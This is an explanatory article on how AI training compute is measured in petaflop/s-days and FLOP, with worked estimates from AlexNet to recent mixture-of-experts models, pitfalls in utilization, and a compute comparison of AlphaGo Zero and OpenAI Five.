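# Measuring AI training compute in petaflop/s-days, and what the growth of the largest training runs implies

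## What a petaflop/s-day measures

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI system. In *AI and compute* (2018), an analysis for OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez listed compute as one of three drivers of AI progress, along with better algorithms and more data, and said it was far easier to quantify than the other two. They measured it in petaflop/s-days. Their main claim was that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months. How reliable that claim is depends first on what they counted as compute and what they left out.

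### How training turns into a count of operations

In AI, a model is a computer program that turns an input into an output. It might turn a photograph into a label, or half a sentence into a guess at the next word. The largest models are neural networks, which the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes as mathematical structures of interconnected nodes, loosely inspired by the brain. Each connection between two nodes has an adjustable number, called a parameter, and training is the search for parameter values that make the outputs good.

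Training usually starts from random parameter values. The developer feeds in examples from a dataset in batches. For each example, the computer runs a forward pass, which computes the network's output from the input, layer by layer. It then compares this output with the right answer and expresses the gap as a single number, the loss. The backward pass works back through the layers from the loss to calculate how a small change in each parameter would raise or lower the loss. The computer then adjusts all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss and moves on to the next batch. Going through the whole dataset once is called an epoch. AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012 and one of the earliest systems in OpenAI's series, trained on 1.2 million images for 90 epochs, which took 108 million forward passes and as many backward passes.

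Almost all of this work is multiplication and addition, and one can count it by hand. A layer that connects 1,000 nodes to another 1,000 has a million connections. In the forward pass, each connection needs one multiplication (the incoming value times the parameter) and one addition (of the result to the receiving node's running total), which makes two million operations in all. *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that keeps public databases on AI training runs, gives the general rule as 2 × N × M operations for a layer from N nodes to M. The few other operations are too small a share of the total to matter.

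In each layer, the backward pass calculates how the loss changes with the layer's own parameters and computes an error signal to pass to the layer before. Each calculation takes about as many operations as the forward pass, so in this example the backward pass takes about four million operations and the whole cycle about six million, or six per parameter. For the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives the same figure of about six operations per parameter for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text.

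The two-to-one ratio is a rule of thumb. The ratio is one to one in a network's first layer, which has no earlier layer to send an error signal to. Very small batches raise it, because the computer updates the parameters so often that the updates add noticeably to the computation. Epoch AI found ratios between 1:1 and 3:1 depending on such details, with deep image networks trained on large batches almost always close to 2:1. The figure of six operations per parameter also assumes that the network uses each parameter once per example. Image networks like AlexNet apply the same parameters at many positions in a picture, so for them it is safer to count two operations per connection in the forward pass.

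Some systems produce their own training examples. In reinforcement learning, a model acts in an environment, such as a game, and receives rewards that depend on the outcome. Training then adjusts the parameters so that actions that led to high rewards become more likely. In self-play, the model plays against itself. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner et al., 2019) describes how OpenAI Five, a system that plays the video game Dota 2, trained against its latest version in 80 per cent of games and against older versions in the other 20 per cent. Choosing the moves in those games also takes forward passes, which a count of training compute may include or leave out.

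### Work and speed

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers in floating-point format, which computers usually use for numbers with a fractional part. FLOPs measure an amount of work. A chip's speed is the number of FLOPs it performs per second, written FLOP/s. The two are easy to confuse because "FLOPs" often means operations, "FLOPS" often means operations per second, and many authors are careless about the capital letter.

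OpenAI's own calculation for AlexNet shows how easily a speed can be confused with an amount. It gives the rating of one graphics card as 1.58 × 10^−3 PF, a speed in petaflops (10^15 operations per second), and the result as 500 PF, a total of 500 × 10^15 operations. Anyone who took the second figure for a speed would think two gaming cards were faster than any supercomputer of 2012. It helps to use visibly different units for the two quantities. *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours? (2022)* gives the throughput of each graphics processor in FLOPS and the budget of the whole project in petaflop-days.

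The petaflop/s-day, or pfs-day, is a unit of work made from a speed and a time. A day has 24 × 60 × 60 = 86,400 seconds, and therefore

1 pfs-day = 10^15 FLOP/s × 86,400 s = 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP.

OpenAI and Epoch AI's guide both round this to about 10^20, which adds 16 per cent. The difference is harmless for estimates meant to be right within a factor of two or three, as OpenAI's were, but unnecessary when converting a figure worked out to three digits.

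OpenAI called the unit "a mental convenience, similar to kW-hr for energy". A kilowatt is a rate of energy use, and a kilowatt-hour is the energy a one-kilowatt heater uses in an hour or a 100-watt lamp uses in ten. Similarly, one pfs-day is the work done by a machine that sustains 10^15 operations per second for a day, by a machine a tenth as fast running for ten days, or by 24 of the faster machines in an hour. The figure doesn't show how long the run took or how many chips it used. It doesn't give the cost either, just as a number of kilowatt-hours doesn't give the electricity bill without the tariff.

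### What the 2018 analysis counted

Amodei and Hernandez counted the operations that a training run performed, not those its hardware could have performed at its rated peak. Processors spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. According to *Estimation*, the compute section of Epoch AI's database documentation, large runs spread over many chips typically reach 30 to 50 per cent of peak speed. This share is called the utilization. Nvidia's V100 graphics processor has a peak of 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, so eight of them have a combined peak of one petaflop/s. At 30 per cent utilization, they need more than three days to complete one pfs-day of work. A count based on peak speed would give more than three pfs-days for the same period.

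They also counted an addition and a multiplication as two operations. In a neural network the two nearly always come as a pair, which many chips carry out as a single instruction and some authors and measuring software count as one operation. OpenAI's estimate for ResNet, another image network, starts from a published figure of 11.4 billion "add-multiplies" per forward pass, which has to be doubled to give the number of operations. Epoch AI also counts the pair as two, since chip makers usually do so in their speed ratings. Scientific computing has had finer scales. Netlib's *Terms*, a page of definitions from a lecture, counts a division or a square root as four operations and a logarithm as eight. The weight given to such operations hardly matters for neural networks, because they make up so little of the total.

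OpenAI counted every addition or multiplication as one operation, whatever the numerical precision, and acknowledged that this makes "FLOP" a slight misnomer. Epoch AI does the same today, and for some older models it also reports operations on whole numbers as FLOP. This rule keeps the counting simple but makes comparisons across many years less reliable. A computer can store a number in 32 bits, or in 16 or fewer, and suitable hardware handles the shorter numbers much faster. For the hardware behind papers published in 2018, Epoch AI's guide gives an average peak speed of 9.4 × 10^12 FLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic and 1.1 × 10^14 in 16-bit, almost twelve times as much. A laboratory that switched to the shorter format could therefore perform many more operations for the same money, so some of the growth in FLOP over the past decade comes from operations that are individually cheaper and less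 exact.

OpenAI's count also left out ensembles, which are groups of separately trained networks whose outputs developers combine to get a better result. OpenAI wrote only that it ignored them, which probably means that it counted only the compute used to train one network in each ensemble.

The last convention is what to count as part of a training run. OpenAI counted the compute used to train a single model, arguing that this number is the most likely to track how powerful the best models are. The figure leaves out trial runs and the compute used to answer users once the model is finished, and it does not measure the capacity of a company's data centres. Epoch AI, which also counts only the final training run, has estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5 took less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5, but that the company probably spent more on developing GPT-5 if experiments are included.

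The line between a final run and the trials before it can be hard to draw, and where it falls greatly affects OpenAI's figure for Neural Architecture Search, a method in which a program proposes network designs, trains each one and learns from the results which designs to propose next. OpenAI's operation count for it is 22 pfs-days, which includes training all 12,800 candidate networks. A single candidate accounts for less than 0.002 pfs-days. Including them all is defensible, since the researchers were training the search itself. But if an engineer had tried the same 12,800 designs by hand, the single-model rule would have counted only the last one.

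### From AlexNet to Grok 4

One pfs-day is 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. The examples below range from the start of OpenAI's series to the largest publicly known training run.

| | pfs-days | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | 0.0058 | 5.0 × 10^17 |
| OpenAI Five (2019) | 770 | 6.7 × 10^22 |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3,640 | 3.14 × 10^23 |
| Threshold in the EU's AI Act | about 116,000 | 10^25 |
| Grok 4 (2025) | about 5.8 million | 5 × 10^26 |

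The table's entries vary in reliability and completeness. Berner and colleagues give 770 ± 50 petaflop/s-days for OpenAI Five, which includes the compute for updating the network but not for the forward passes that generated the games. For GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners (2020)* gives the total in both units, and the two agree up to rounding: 3.14 × 10^23 operations divided by 8.64 × 10^19 operations per petaflop/s-day is 3,634, and the paper gives 3,640. In September 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, a language model from Elon Musk's company xAI, as the largest known training run, though its estimate rests on public statements from xAI that are often vague. As listed, the table's figures span a factor of a billion.

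Most recent work, such as *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training (2026)*, reports plain FLOP instead of pfs-days. Our World in Data describes FLOP as the predominant measure of training computation. Kaplan and colleagues still reported their results in pfs-days in 2020, but *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models (2022)*, an influential study of how to divide a compute budget between model size and data, listed its budgets in FLOP. The older unit still appears occasionally, as in *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks? (2026)*.

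The reasons for the change are probably mundane. The pfs-day was convenient when the largest runs came to numbers like 5 or 770, but a run of 5.8 million pfs-days is large enough to need powers of ten again. The standard formulas give FLOP directly, so converting to pfs-days adds a step, and people may use different conversion factors, either 10^20 or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. Legislation has since given developers another reason to use FLOP. The AI Act attaches duties to models whose cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025, *Training Compute Thresholds*), and a company that has to determine whether it is above that threshold will measure its compute in the same unit.

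## Estimating training compute from the model or from the hardware

When a developer doesn't publish a model's training compute, outsiders can estimate it in two ways. An operation count multiplies the number of operations the network needs for one training example by the number of examples. The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by their speed, the length of the run and the share of that speed used for training. OpenAI could count operations for most of the systems in its 2018 analysis. It used the hardware method for a sizeable minority whose papers described the network in too little detail, and wherever it could, it used both methods to check its estimates.

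### Counting operations

The operation count comes down to one line:

training compute = operations per forward pass × 3 × number of examples × passes over the data.

The 3 stands for one forward pass plus a backward pass that costs about twice as much. OpenAI illustrates the formula with ResNet, which needs 11.4 billion multiply-adds, or twice as many operations, per forward pass. The dataset had 1.2 million images, and training went through it 128 times:

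11.4 × 10^9 × 2 × 3 × 1.2 × 10^6 × 128 = 1.05 × 10^19 FLOP.

Dividing by 8.64 × 10^19 gives 0.12 pfs-days. OpenAI printed 0.117, apparently because of rounding along the way.

The only input that takes real effort to find is the number of operations per forward pass. If the paper doesn't give it, one has to add up the operations in each layer. OpenAI did this for DQN, a system that learned to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen. DQN's first layer applies 16 filters, each with 8 × 8 × 3 parameters, at 20 × 20 positions in the picture. This layer uses each of its 3,072 parameters 400 times, for 1.23 million multiply-adds. The next layer uses each of its 8,192 parameters 81 times, which adds 0.66 million. The last layer in the count is fully connected and uses each of its 663,552 parameters once. Together the layers have about 675,000 parameters and perform 2.56 million multiply-adds,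 so assuming one multiply-add per parameter would give a count almost four times too low. Training consisted of 5 million updates on 32 examples each, for a total of about 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP, or 0.000028 pfs-days.

Recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, also reuse their parameters. DeepSpeech 2, a speech recognizer, runs all its main layers 50 times for every second of audio. Each time step therefore counts as an example, and 12,000 hours of speech contain 2.16 billion of them. With 98 million multiply-adds per step and 20 passes over the data, the estimate is 2.5 × 10^19 FLOP, or 0.29 pfs-days.

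Epoch AI tried several profilers, which are programs that record what a network computes, and found none that measured a full training run reliably. Some overcounted, and others skipped operations they didn't recognize. Tools that measure only the forward pass did work, so a sensible procedure is to profile one forward pass, check whether the tool counts a multiply-add as one operation or two, and multiply the result by 3.

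### The shortcut for language models

A Transformer takes about six operations per parameter for every training token, two of them in the forward pass. With N parameters and D tokens, the total C is therefore

C ≈ 6ND.

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The formula gives 6 × 175 × 10^9 × 300 × 10^9 = 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP, or 3,646 pfs-days. The published figure is 3,640. GPT-3's developers used the same formula with the unrounded parameter count of 174.6 billion, so the match does not independently confirm the estimate.

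Some researchers prefer the formula even when they could have measured compute directly. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* reports 6ND for all its training runs rather than measured chip time, so that differences between implementations don't affect the comparison. The result is closer to a standardized indicator of a run's size than to a measurement of the compute it used. For an ordinary model with a short context, the two are nearly the same, but several features of recent models require care with N, D or the formula itself.

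D is the number of tokens the model processed, including repeats. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes Beam, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) from the company Reflection. Beam's training data contained 13.7 trillion unique tokens, but the developers repeated the better parts, so the model processed 23.8 trillion. Using the smaller number for D would make the compute estimate too low by a factor of 1.7.

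In a mixture-of-experts model, the N in 6ND should be the number of parameters active for each token. Most layers in such a model contain many small subnetworks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them to process each token. Beam, like many recent language models, uses this design. It has 256 experts in each of these layers and uses 8 at a time, so only 23.4 billion of its 501.3 billion parameters are active for any one token. Using the total would inflate the compute estimate by a factor of 21. The factor would be 31 for Trinity Large, which *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes as having 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active.

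6ND leaves out the operations that a Transformer's attention layers use to compare tokens with one another, which grow with the context length L. A standard layer of width d has about 12d² parameters, so it takes 24d² operations per token in the forward pass. Epoch AI's operation table implies that the comparisons add about 4Ld, or 2Ld on average in a language model, where each token is compared only with those before it. In a language model, the comparisons therefore increase the layer's operations by a fraction of about L/(12d). For a layer 4,096 wide, that is 8 per cent at a context of 4,096 tokens and 67 per cent at 32,768.

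*Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) reports that training a model with 259 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens took 27.9 GPU-hours at a context of 512 tokens and 83.4 GPU-hours at 32,000. The formula gives 1.6 × 10^19 FLOP for both runs. Some of the extra time may not come from extra operations, since GPUs also tend to run less efficiently on long sequences.

Many newer designs limit these comparisons. In Beam, five out of six attention layers attend to only the previous 512 tokens. Even with sequences of 16,384 tokens, the comparisons made up about 2 per cent of the operations in the main training stage, so 6ND is accurate enough for that stage. If the same model is then trained on contexts of hundreds of thousands of tokens, estimating the compute for that extra stage requires the fuller formula.

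### Counting chips and hours

If a paper is vague about the network but names the hardware, the estimate is

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × time × utilization.

AlexNet's developers trained it on two GTX 580 graphics cards for "between five and six days". Each card has a peak speed of 1.58 × 10^12 FLOP/s. OpenAI took 5.5 days and assumed a utilization of 33 per cent:

2 × 1.58 × 10^12 × 5.5 × 86,400 × 0.33 = 4.96 × 10^17 FLOP.

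OpenAI rounded this up and published 0.0058 pfs-days. The operation count uses completely different inputs (0.75 billion multiply-adds per image, 1.2 million images and 90 passes), and OpenAI's result was 0.0054 pfs-days. Without the rounding, the two estimates are even closer, at 0.0057 and 0.0056.

OpenAI's appendix includes both calculations for four other systems. The table below shows the results for all five, recalculated from the printed inputs. VGG is an image network and Seq2Seq is a translation system. The last column is the operation count divided by the number of operations the hardware could have done at peak speed. If the count is right, this ratio is the utilization.

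| | Operation count (pfs-days) | Hardware method (pfs-days) | Utilization implied by the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.0056 | 0.0057 | 32% |
| VGG | 0.099 | 0.101 | 32% |
| Seq2Seq | 0.129 | 0.092 | 46% |
| DeepSpeech 2 | 0.294 | 0.240 | 61% |
| Neural Architecture Search | 22.2 | 31.0 | 24% |

No pair differs by more than a factor of 1.4, and Epoch AI found gaps of at most 1.7 when it made the same comparison for a few models. For Seq2Seq, OpenAI printed an operation count of 0.085, but its own inputs multiply to 0.129. The 61 per cent for DeepSpeech 2 also looks high for sixteen graphics processors working together in the mid-2010s (OpenAI assumed 50), so one of the inputs is probably wrong. Errors of this size are too small to matter on a chart that spans five orders of magnitude, but they matter when comparing two neighbouring points on it.

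### Why chips run below their peak

The hardware method requires an estimate of utilization, which datasheets don't list. OpenAI assumed 33 per cent for GPUs and 17 per cent for CPUs, based on its own experience, unless it had better information. Epoch AI's guide later suggested 30 per cent for large language models and 40 per cent for other networks, and cited an estimate of 25 per cent for GPT-3.

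Most of the loss comes from waiting for data from memory or other chips, but layers of an awkward size can also leave parts of a chip idle. Small details can slow training noticeably. During Beam's development, the engineers found that one routine for rescaling numbers took up so much of each chip that the exchange of data with other chips stalled. Replacing that routine shortened every training step by 10 per cent.

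Small runs of dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, come closest to the peak. *Neurograf v1* (2026) describes five Romanian language models trained on four of Nvidia's H100 chips. The whole campaign took 9.06 × 10^21 FLOP and 59.2 days. The four chips have a combined peak of 3.96 × 10^15 FLOP/s, so average utilization was 45 per cent. The mid-sized models reached about 50 per cent, while the smallest and the largest did clearly worse. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reports 39 to 42 per cent for small models on 80 and 160 chips of the same generation.

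Larger runs have lower utilization. *Apertus* (2025) reports that training a dense 70-billion-parameter model took 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP and around 6 million GPU-hours. At a peak of 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s per chip, that is 32 per cent utilization, almost exactly what OpenAI assumed in 2018. But the 6 million hours exclude failures and downtime. Including overheads, the developers estimate 90 days on 4,096 chips, or 8.8 million GPU-hours, which reduces utilization to 21 per cent.

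Utilization is lower still for mixture-of-experts models. Their experts usually sit on different chips, so tokens have to be sent to the right expert and back, and each expert processes only a small share of the batch. *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports that, under controlled conditions, average utilization was 35.7 per cent for models with a single expert and 22.0 per cent for models with 32. Beam reached 21 per cent on 6,144 Nvidia GB300 chips.

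Published utilization figures need careful reading because developers measure them over different periods. Beam's 21 per cent refers to steady running. The run stopped and restarted 103 times, and after a typical restart the chips took about an hour to get back near full speed. Including those slow starts, utilization averaged 18 per cent over all executed steps. Only 77 per cent of the 21.9 days went into steps that contributed to the final model. The rest went on detecting faults, reloading, repeating lost work, and 1.7 days when the cluster was used for other work. Multiplying 18 per cent by 77 per cent gives a utilization of about 14 per cent for the whole period.

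Developers also differ in what they count as useful work. Most now report "model FLOPs utilization", or MFU, which includes only the operations that the network requires. To save memory, some developers discard the intermediate results of the forward pass and recompute them during the backward pass. That adds a second forward pass, so the chips perform about 8ND operations, of which MFU counts only 6ND.

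The definition of MFU can also distort the figure for long contexts. Beam's reported utilization falls to 13.7 per cent at a context of 32,000 tokens and 7.7 per cent at 512,000. The developers calculate MFU from 6N operations per token, which leaves out the comparisons between tokens. These comparisons make up a much larger share of the work in long contexts, so omitting them probably explains part of the fall.

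### Choosing the peak speed

A chip's datasheet lists a peak speed for each number format, and the estimate should use the one for the format used in training. If the paper doesn't name the format, Epoch AI suggests assuming 32-bit for work before 2019, when few researchers used anything shorter, and 16-bit for large models from companies. For Image GPT, a model that generates pictures, OpenAI reported 2,500 V100-days of training without naming a format. Epoch AI assumed 16-bit arithmetic, with a peak of 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP/s, and 30 per cent utilization, which gave 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP, or 94 pfs-days. The V100's 32-bit peak is 1.57 × 10^13 FLOP/s, so if OpenAI used that format, the estimate is eight times too high.

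For newer chips, the choice is more often between the 16-bit peak speed and the 8-bit peak, which is about twice as high. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025) estimates how many chips Brazil or Mexico would need to train its own model. It multiplies the H100's 8-bit peak of 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s by a utilization of 55.2 per cent. The result, 1.1 × 10^15 FLOP/s, is higher than the chip's 16-bit peak. Few of the runs described above reached even half of the 16-bit peak, so the paper's chip estimate is probably much too low.

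Sparsity can also double the speed listed on a datasheet. Nvidia's recent chips can skip half of the multiplications if half of the parameters are zero in a fixed pattern, and an asterisk marks the speeds that assume this. Ordinary training has no such pattern, so the estimate should use the "dense" speed.

Utilization figures occasionally use a peak other than the datasheet's. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports 449 × 10^12 FLOP/s per chip and an "achievable" utilization of 57 per cent, meaning 57 per cent of the best speed anyone has measured in practice, about 790 × 10^12 FLOP/s. The same run's utilization is 45 per cent of the datasheet peak, so multiplying the datasheet peak by 57 per cent would overestimate its compute by a quarter.

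A hardware-based estimate also depends on what the paper counts as one chip. AMD's MI250 board carries two processors, which software lists as separate devices, so *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) specifies that its eight devices are four accelerators, "not eight MI250 boards". Nvidia's older K80 board also carries two processors, and OpenAI may have miscounted them in its own series. OpenAI's estimate of 5.0 pfs-days for Xception, an image network, multiplies 60 K80 "GPUs" by 8.5 × 10^12 FLOP/s, which is roughly the rating of a full board. If the 60 GPUs were single processors, the correct figure is 2.5 pfs-days.

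### Both methods on a 2026 model

Beam's developers published enough to try both methods on it. The operation count is

6 × 23.4 × 10^9 × 23.8 × 10^12 = 3.34 × 10^24 FLOP, or 38,700 pfs-days.

Based on the layer sizes in the *Beam Model Technical Report*, 0.78 billion of the 23.4 billion active parameters are in the input embedding, a table in which the model looks up a list of numbers for each token. The lookup takes no multiplication, so excluding the table lowers the compute estimate by 3 per cent, to 37,400 pfs-days. Including the attention comparisons would add 2 per cent.

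For the hardware method, the developers give a dense 16-bit peak of 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP/s per chip. The 6,144 chips together could therefore do 1.38 × 10^19 operations per second, and 302,700 pfs-days of work in 21.9 days. Applying the average utilization of 18 per cent and the 77 per cent of time that counted gives

302,700 × 0.18 × 0.77 = 42,000 pfs-days.

That is 8 per cent above the simple operation count, and rounding in the 18 per cent figure explains up to 3 points of the gap. The agreement is reassuring, but it is weaker evidence than AlexNet's because the developers calculated their utilization from the number of active parameters. If 6ND were a bad description of Beam, both estimates would share the error. The comparison does show that the published tokens, chips, days and percentages are consistent with one another.

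Someone who knew only the chips and the dates would have made a much worse estimate. Using OpenAI's 33 per cent utilization gives 99,900 pfs-days, 2.6 times the operation count. Even the reported 21 per cent utilization, applied to all 21.9 days, gives 63,600 pfs-days.

All these figures are for pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text. They leave out the shorter training stages that followed and the four weeks of reinforcement learning on about 10,500 chips, most of which produced rollouts.

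EngGPT2, an Italian mixture-of-experts model, is a useful second case because its developers used the hardware method themselves. Ciarfaglia, Cipolla and colleagues (2026), in *EngGPT2*, multiply 235,000 hours on Nvidia's A100 chips by 21 per cent of the 16-bit peak of 3.12 × 10^14 FLOP/s and get 5.5 × 10^22 FLOP for pretraining. With 3 billion active parameters and 2.5 trillion tokens, 6ND gives only 4.5 × 10^22. Rounding explains some of the difference, since the developers also give the active share as 20.27 per cent of 16 billion parameters, or 3.24 billion, which raises the 6ND estimate to 4.9 × 10^22. The hardware estimate is still 14 per cent higher, probably because it applies the speed of the running system to all 235,000 hours, including those lost to overheads.

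The hardware data for Trinity Large are less complete. The operation count is 6 × 13 × 10^9 × 17 × 10^12 = 1.33 × 10^24 FLOP, or 15,300 pfs-days. The developers used 2,048 of Nvidia's B300 chips and had budgeted for just over 30 days, according to Arcee AI's announcement, *Trinity Large*. Assuming the same peak speed per chip as for Beam, the operation count is about 11 per cent of what the hardware could have done in that time. Utilization during training may have been higher, since the rental period probably included other work.

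Over the whole period, training these three sparse models used about 11 to 18 per cent of the chips' peak throughput. Three cases are a small sample, but for a mixture-of-experts model on recent hardware, this range is a better first guess than 33 per cent.

### How far off an estimate can be

OpenAI aimed for estimates accurate to within a factor of 2 to 3. It warned that the hardware method "can easily be off by a factor of 2 or occasionally more". For the pre-2012 systems it added later, it aimed only for the right order of magnitude.

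At least one of the modern estimates is less certain than that. Google's Neural Machine Translation system had a research version and a production version. The hardware method gives 2.4 pfs-days for the research version, which trained on 96 K80s for nine days. The production version trained on 100 to 1,000 times as much data but went through it once instead of ten times, so OpenAI assumed it needed 10 to 100 times the compute. OpenAI multiplied by the geometric mean of that range, about 32, and got 79 pfs-days, but the same reasoning allows anything from 24 to 240.

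Developers could remove most of this uncertainty with a few lines of text. The disclosure criteria in *What Carries Forward?* (2026) ask for the compute of the final training run to one significant figure, how the developer measured it, the type of hardware, and the hours used. Rounding to one significant figure never introduces an error of more than 50 per cent. *Samples, Sources, Space* (2026), a study of models trained on images of brain tissue, goes further. It gives 9.42 × 10^22 FLOP and 315,973 accelerator-hours, states that it counts two operations per multiply-add, and lists what it leaves out, from minor operations such as normalization to abandoned training attempts.

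Where a report gives enough for both methods, the quickest test of an estimate is the utilization it implies, which is the operation count divided by the product of the chips' combined peak speed and the length of the run. A result above 100 per cent is impossible, and Epoch AI considers anything over 75 per cent very unlikely even on a single chip. Errors of a factor of 2 are harder to catch now that utilization is often low. Halving or doubling Beam's 13 per cent gives 6 or 26 per cent, neither of which is obviously wrong, so it is safer to check the inputs one by one.

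| Error | Effect on the estimate | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Counting a multiply-add as one operation | 2 times too low | The source speaks of "multiply-adds" or "MACs"; a Transformer comes out at 3ND |
| Forgetting the backward pass | 3 times too low | A Transformer comes out at 2ND |
| Counting a recomputed forward pass | 1.3 times too high | A Transformer comes out at 8ND |
| Using all parameters of a mixture-of-experts model | 21 times too high for Beam, 31 for Trinity Large | Implied utilization far above 100% |
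| Assuming one multiply-add per parameter in an image network | Almost 4 times too low for DQN | The network slides filters over the picture |
| Using the number of different tokens instead of tokens processed | 1.7 times too low for Beam | The report mentions several passes over the data |
| Taking the peak speed with sparsity | 2 times too high | An asterisk on the datasheet |
| Taking the peak speed of the wrong number format | 2 times too high (8-bit for 16-bit), 8 times on a V100 (16-bit for 32-bit) | Assumed working speed is close to or above the peak for the format used |
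| Confusing a board with one of its processors | 2 times too high or too low | Memory per device is half or double the datasheet figure |
| Assuming 33% utilization for a large sparse model | 2.6 times too high for Beam | The operation count is much lower |
| Applying the steady utilization to the whole run | About 1.6 times too high for Beam | The report mentions restarts or downtime |

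## Comparing AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero and OpenAI Five

OpenAI's 2018 chart ends with AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, two game-playing systems from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. A year later, OpenAI published a compute figure for its own game-playing system, OpenAI Five. OpenAI Five took about 100 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, counting only the operations used to update the network. If the count also includes the operations that chose moves in the training games, AlphaGo Zero took more compute than OpenAI Five, probably two to four times as much.

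The narrow count covers only optimization compute, the forward and backward passes that update the network. The wide count adds the forward passes that generate the training games, which reinforcement learning researchers call rollouts. (In the literature on Go programs, a "rollout" is a quick playout of a position to the end of the game. AlphaGo Zero uses none of those.)

### Where the operations go

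Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 × 19 points. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al.) describes how AlphaGo Zero learned the game from self-play alone. Its network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. Before choosing a move, the program runs a tree search of 1,600 simulations, each of which follows a line of moves from the current position. The search favours moves that the network considers likely, that have turned out well in earlier simulations, or that it has rarely tried. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it with one forward pass, and the program updates the average evaluation of each move that led there.

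After 1,600 simulations, the program picks a move based on how often the search chose each one. It also stores the position, the move probabilities from the search and, once the game is over, the winner as one training example. Training then brings the network's output closer to the result of the search. A better network makes the next search stronger, which produces better examples.

AlphaZero uses the same method with 800 simulations per move. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) applied it to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*.

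OpenAI Five plays Dota 2, a game in which two teams of five characters, called heroes, try to destroy each other's base. A separate copy of the network controls each hero. Because OpenAI Five doesn't use search, each copy needs only one forward pass per action. The game runs at 30 frames per second, and OpenAI Five acts on every fourth frame. Berner and colleagues describe a training system in which CPUs ran the game, one pool of GPUs ran the forward passes that chose the actions, and another pool of GPUs, called optimizers, updated the network.

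The number of forward passes per game is similar in the two systems. A 45-minute game of Dota 2 has about 20,000 steps and ten heroes, which makes 200,000 passes. A Go game of 200 moves takes 320,000. But nearly every pass in Dota 2 gives a training example, while in Go it takes 1,600 passes to produce one. If a system makes k forward passes for every example, and training uses each example r times on average, then

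wide count = narrow count × (1 + k / 3r).

The 3 is there because each use of an example in training takes as much compute as three forward passes. The wide count is a third larger than the narrow one when k = 1 and r = 1, and more than 500 times as large if k rises to 1,600.

### The published figure for OpenAI Five

Berner and colleagues calculated optimization compute by dividing the run into segments and adding them up:

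optimization compute = sum over segments of 32 × iterations × number of GPUs × operations per GPU per step.

An iteration consists of 32 steps, each of which adjusts the parameters once. A new segment starts at each major change the developers made to the model or the batch size. TensorFlow's built-in profiler supplied the number of operations per step.

A single multiplication wouldn't have given the compute for the whole run, because the compute per iteration changed so much. In August 2018 the developers doubled the width of the network's LSTM, the part that carries information from one time step to the next. This increased the number of parameters from 44 million to 157 million, so each training step on the same amount of data took about 3.6 times as many operations. The number of optimizer GPUs also varied between 480 and 1,536.

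OpenAI Five's training compute totaled 770 ± 50 pfs-days by 13 April 2019, when it beat the world champions, and 820 ± 50 by 22 April, when OpenAI switched it off. OpenAI's announcement after the match gave 800, which is within the stated error of both figures.

The error margin comes mainly from uncertainty about what to count. The profiler included operations that were unnecessary for playing or training, such as logging and a side prediction of the probability of winning, but left out work on the optimizers' CPUs. The developers estimated the error from these ambiguities at around 5 per cent. They also used a simplified history of the run that did not include every crash and restart, which they thought added at most another 5 per cent.

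The ± 50 does not cover a much larger omission, since optimization accounted for only about 30 per cent of the cost of the run. The GPUs that chose the actions took another 30 per cent, the CPUs that ran the games a further 30, and overheads such as controllers and test matches the remaining 10. If the whole budget had gone on optimizers, it would have paid for about 2,600 pfs-days (770 divided by 0.3), but that figure expresses cost and shouldn't go into a table of operations. Neither the narrow nor the wide count includes running the Dota 2 engine on up to 172,800 CPUs, which is expensive but isn't neural-network computation. Go has no comparable expense, since updating the board after a move takes almost no computation.

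### Surgery and the question of where a run begins

During OpenAI Five's ten months of training, its developers repeatedly changed the model and Valve updated Dota 2. Starting again after each change would have been too slow and expensive, so the developers used a set of techniques they called "surgery" to transfer the trained network into a new version of the model or game without losing its skill.

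Adding nodes to a layer is the simplest case. The developers gave the connections into the new nodes random values and set the connections out of them to zero, so the rest of the network received the same numbers as before and the system played exactly as well. Further training could move the zeros to more useful values. The same method worked for new inputs, such as a timer for an event in the game. It didn't work for doubling the size of the LSTM, which feeds its output back into itself, so the developers used random values small enough not to hurt play. They introduced many changes to the game gradually, raising the share of training games that included each change from 0% to 100%.

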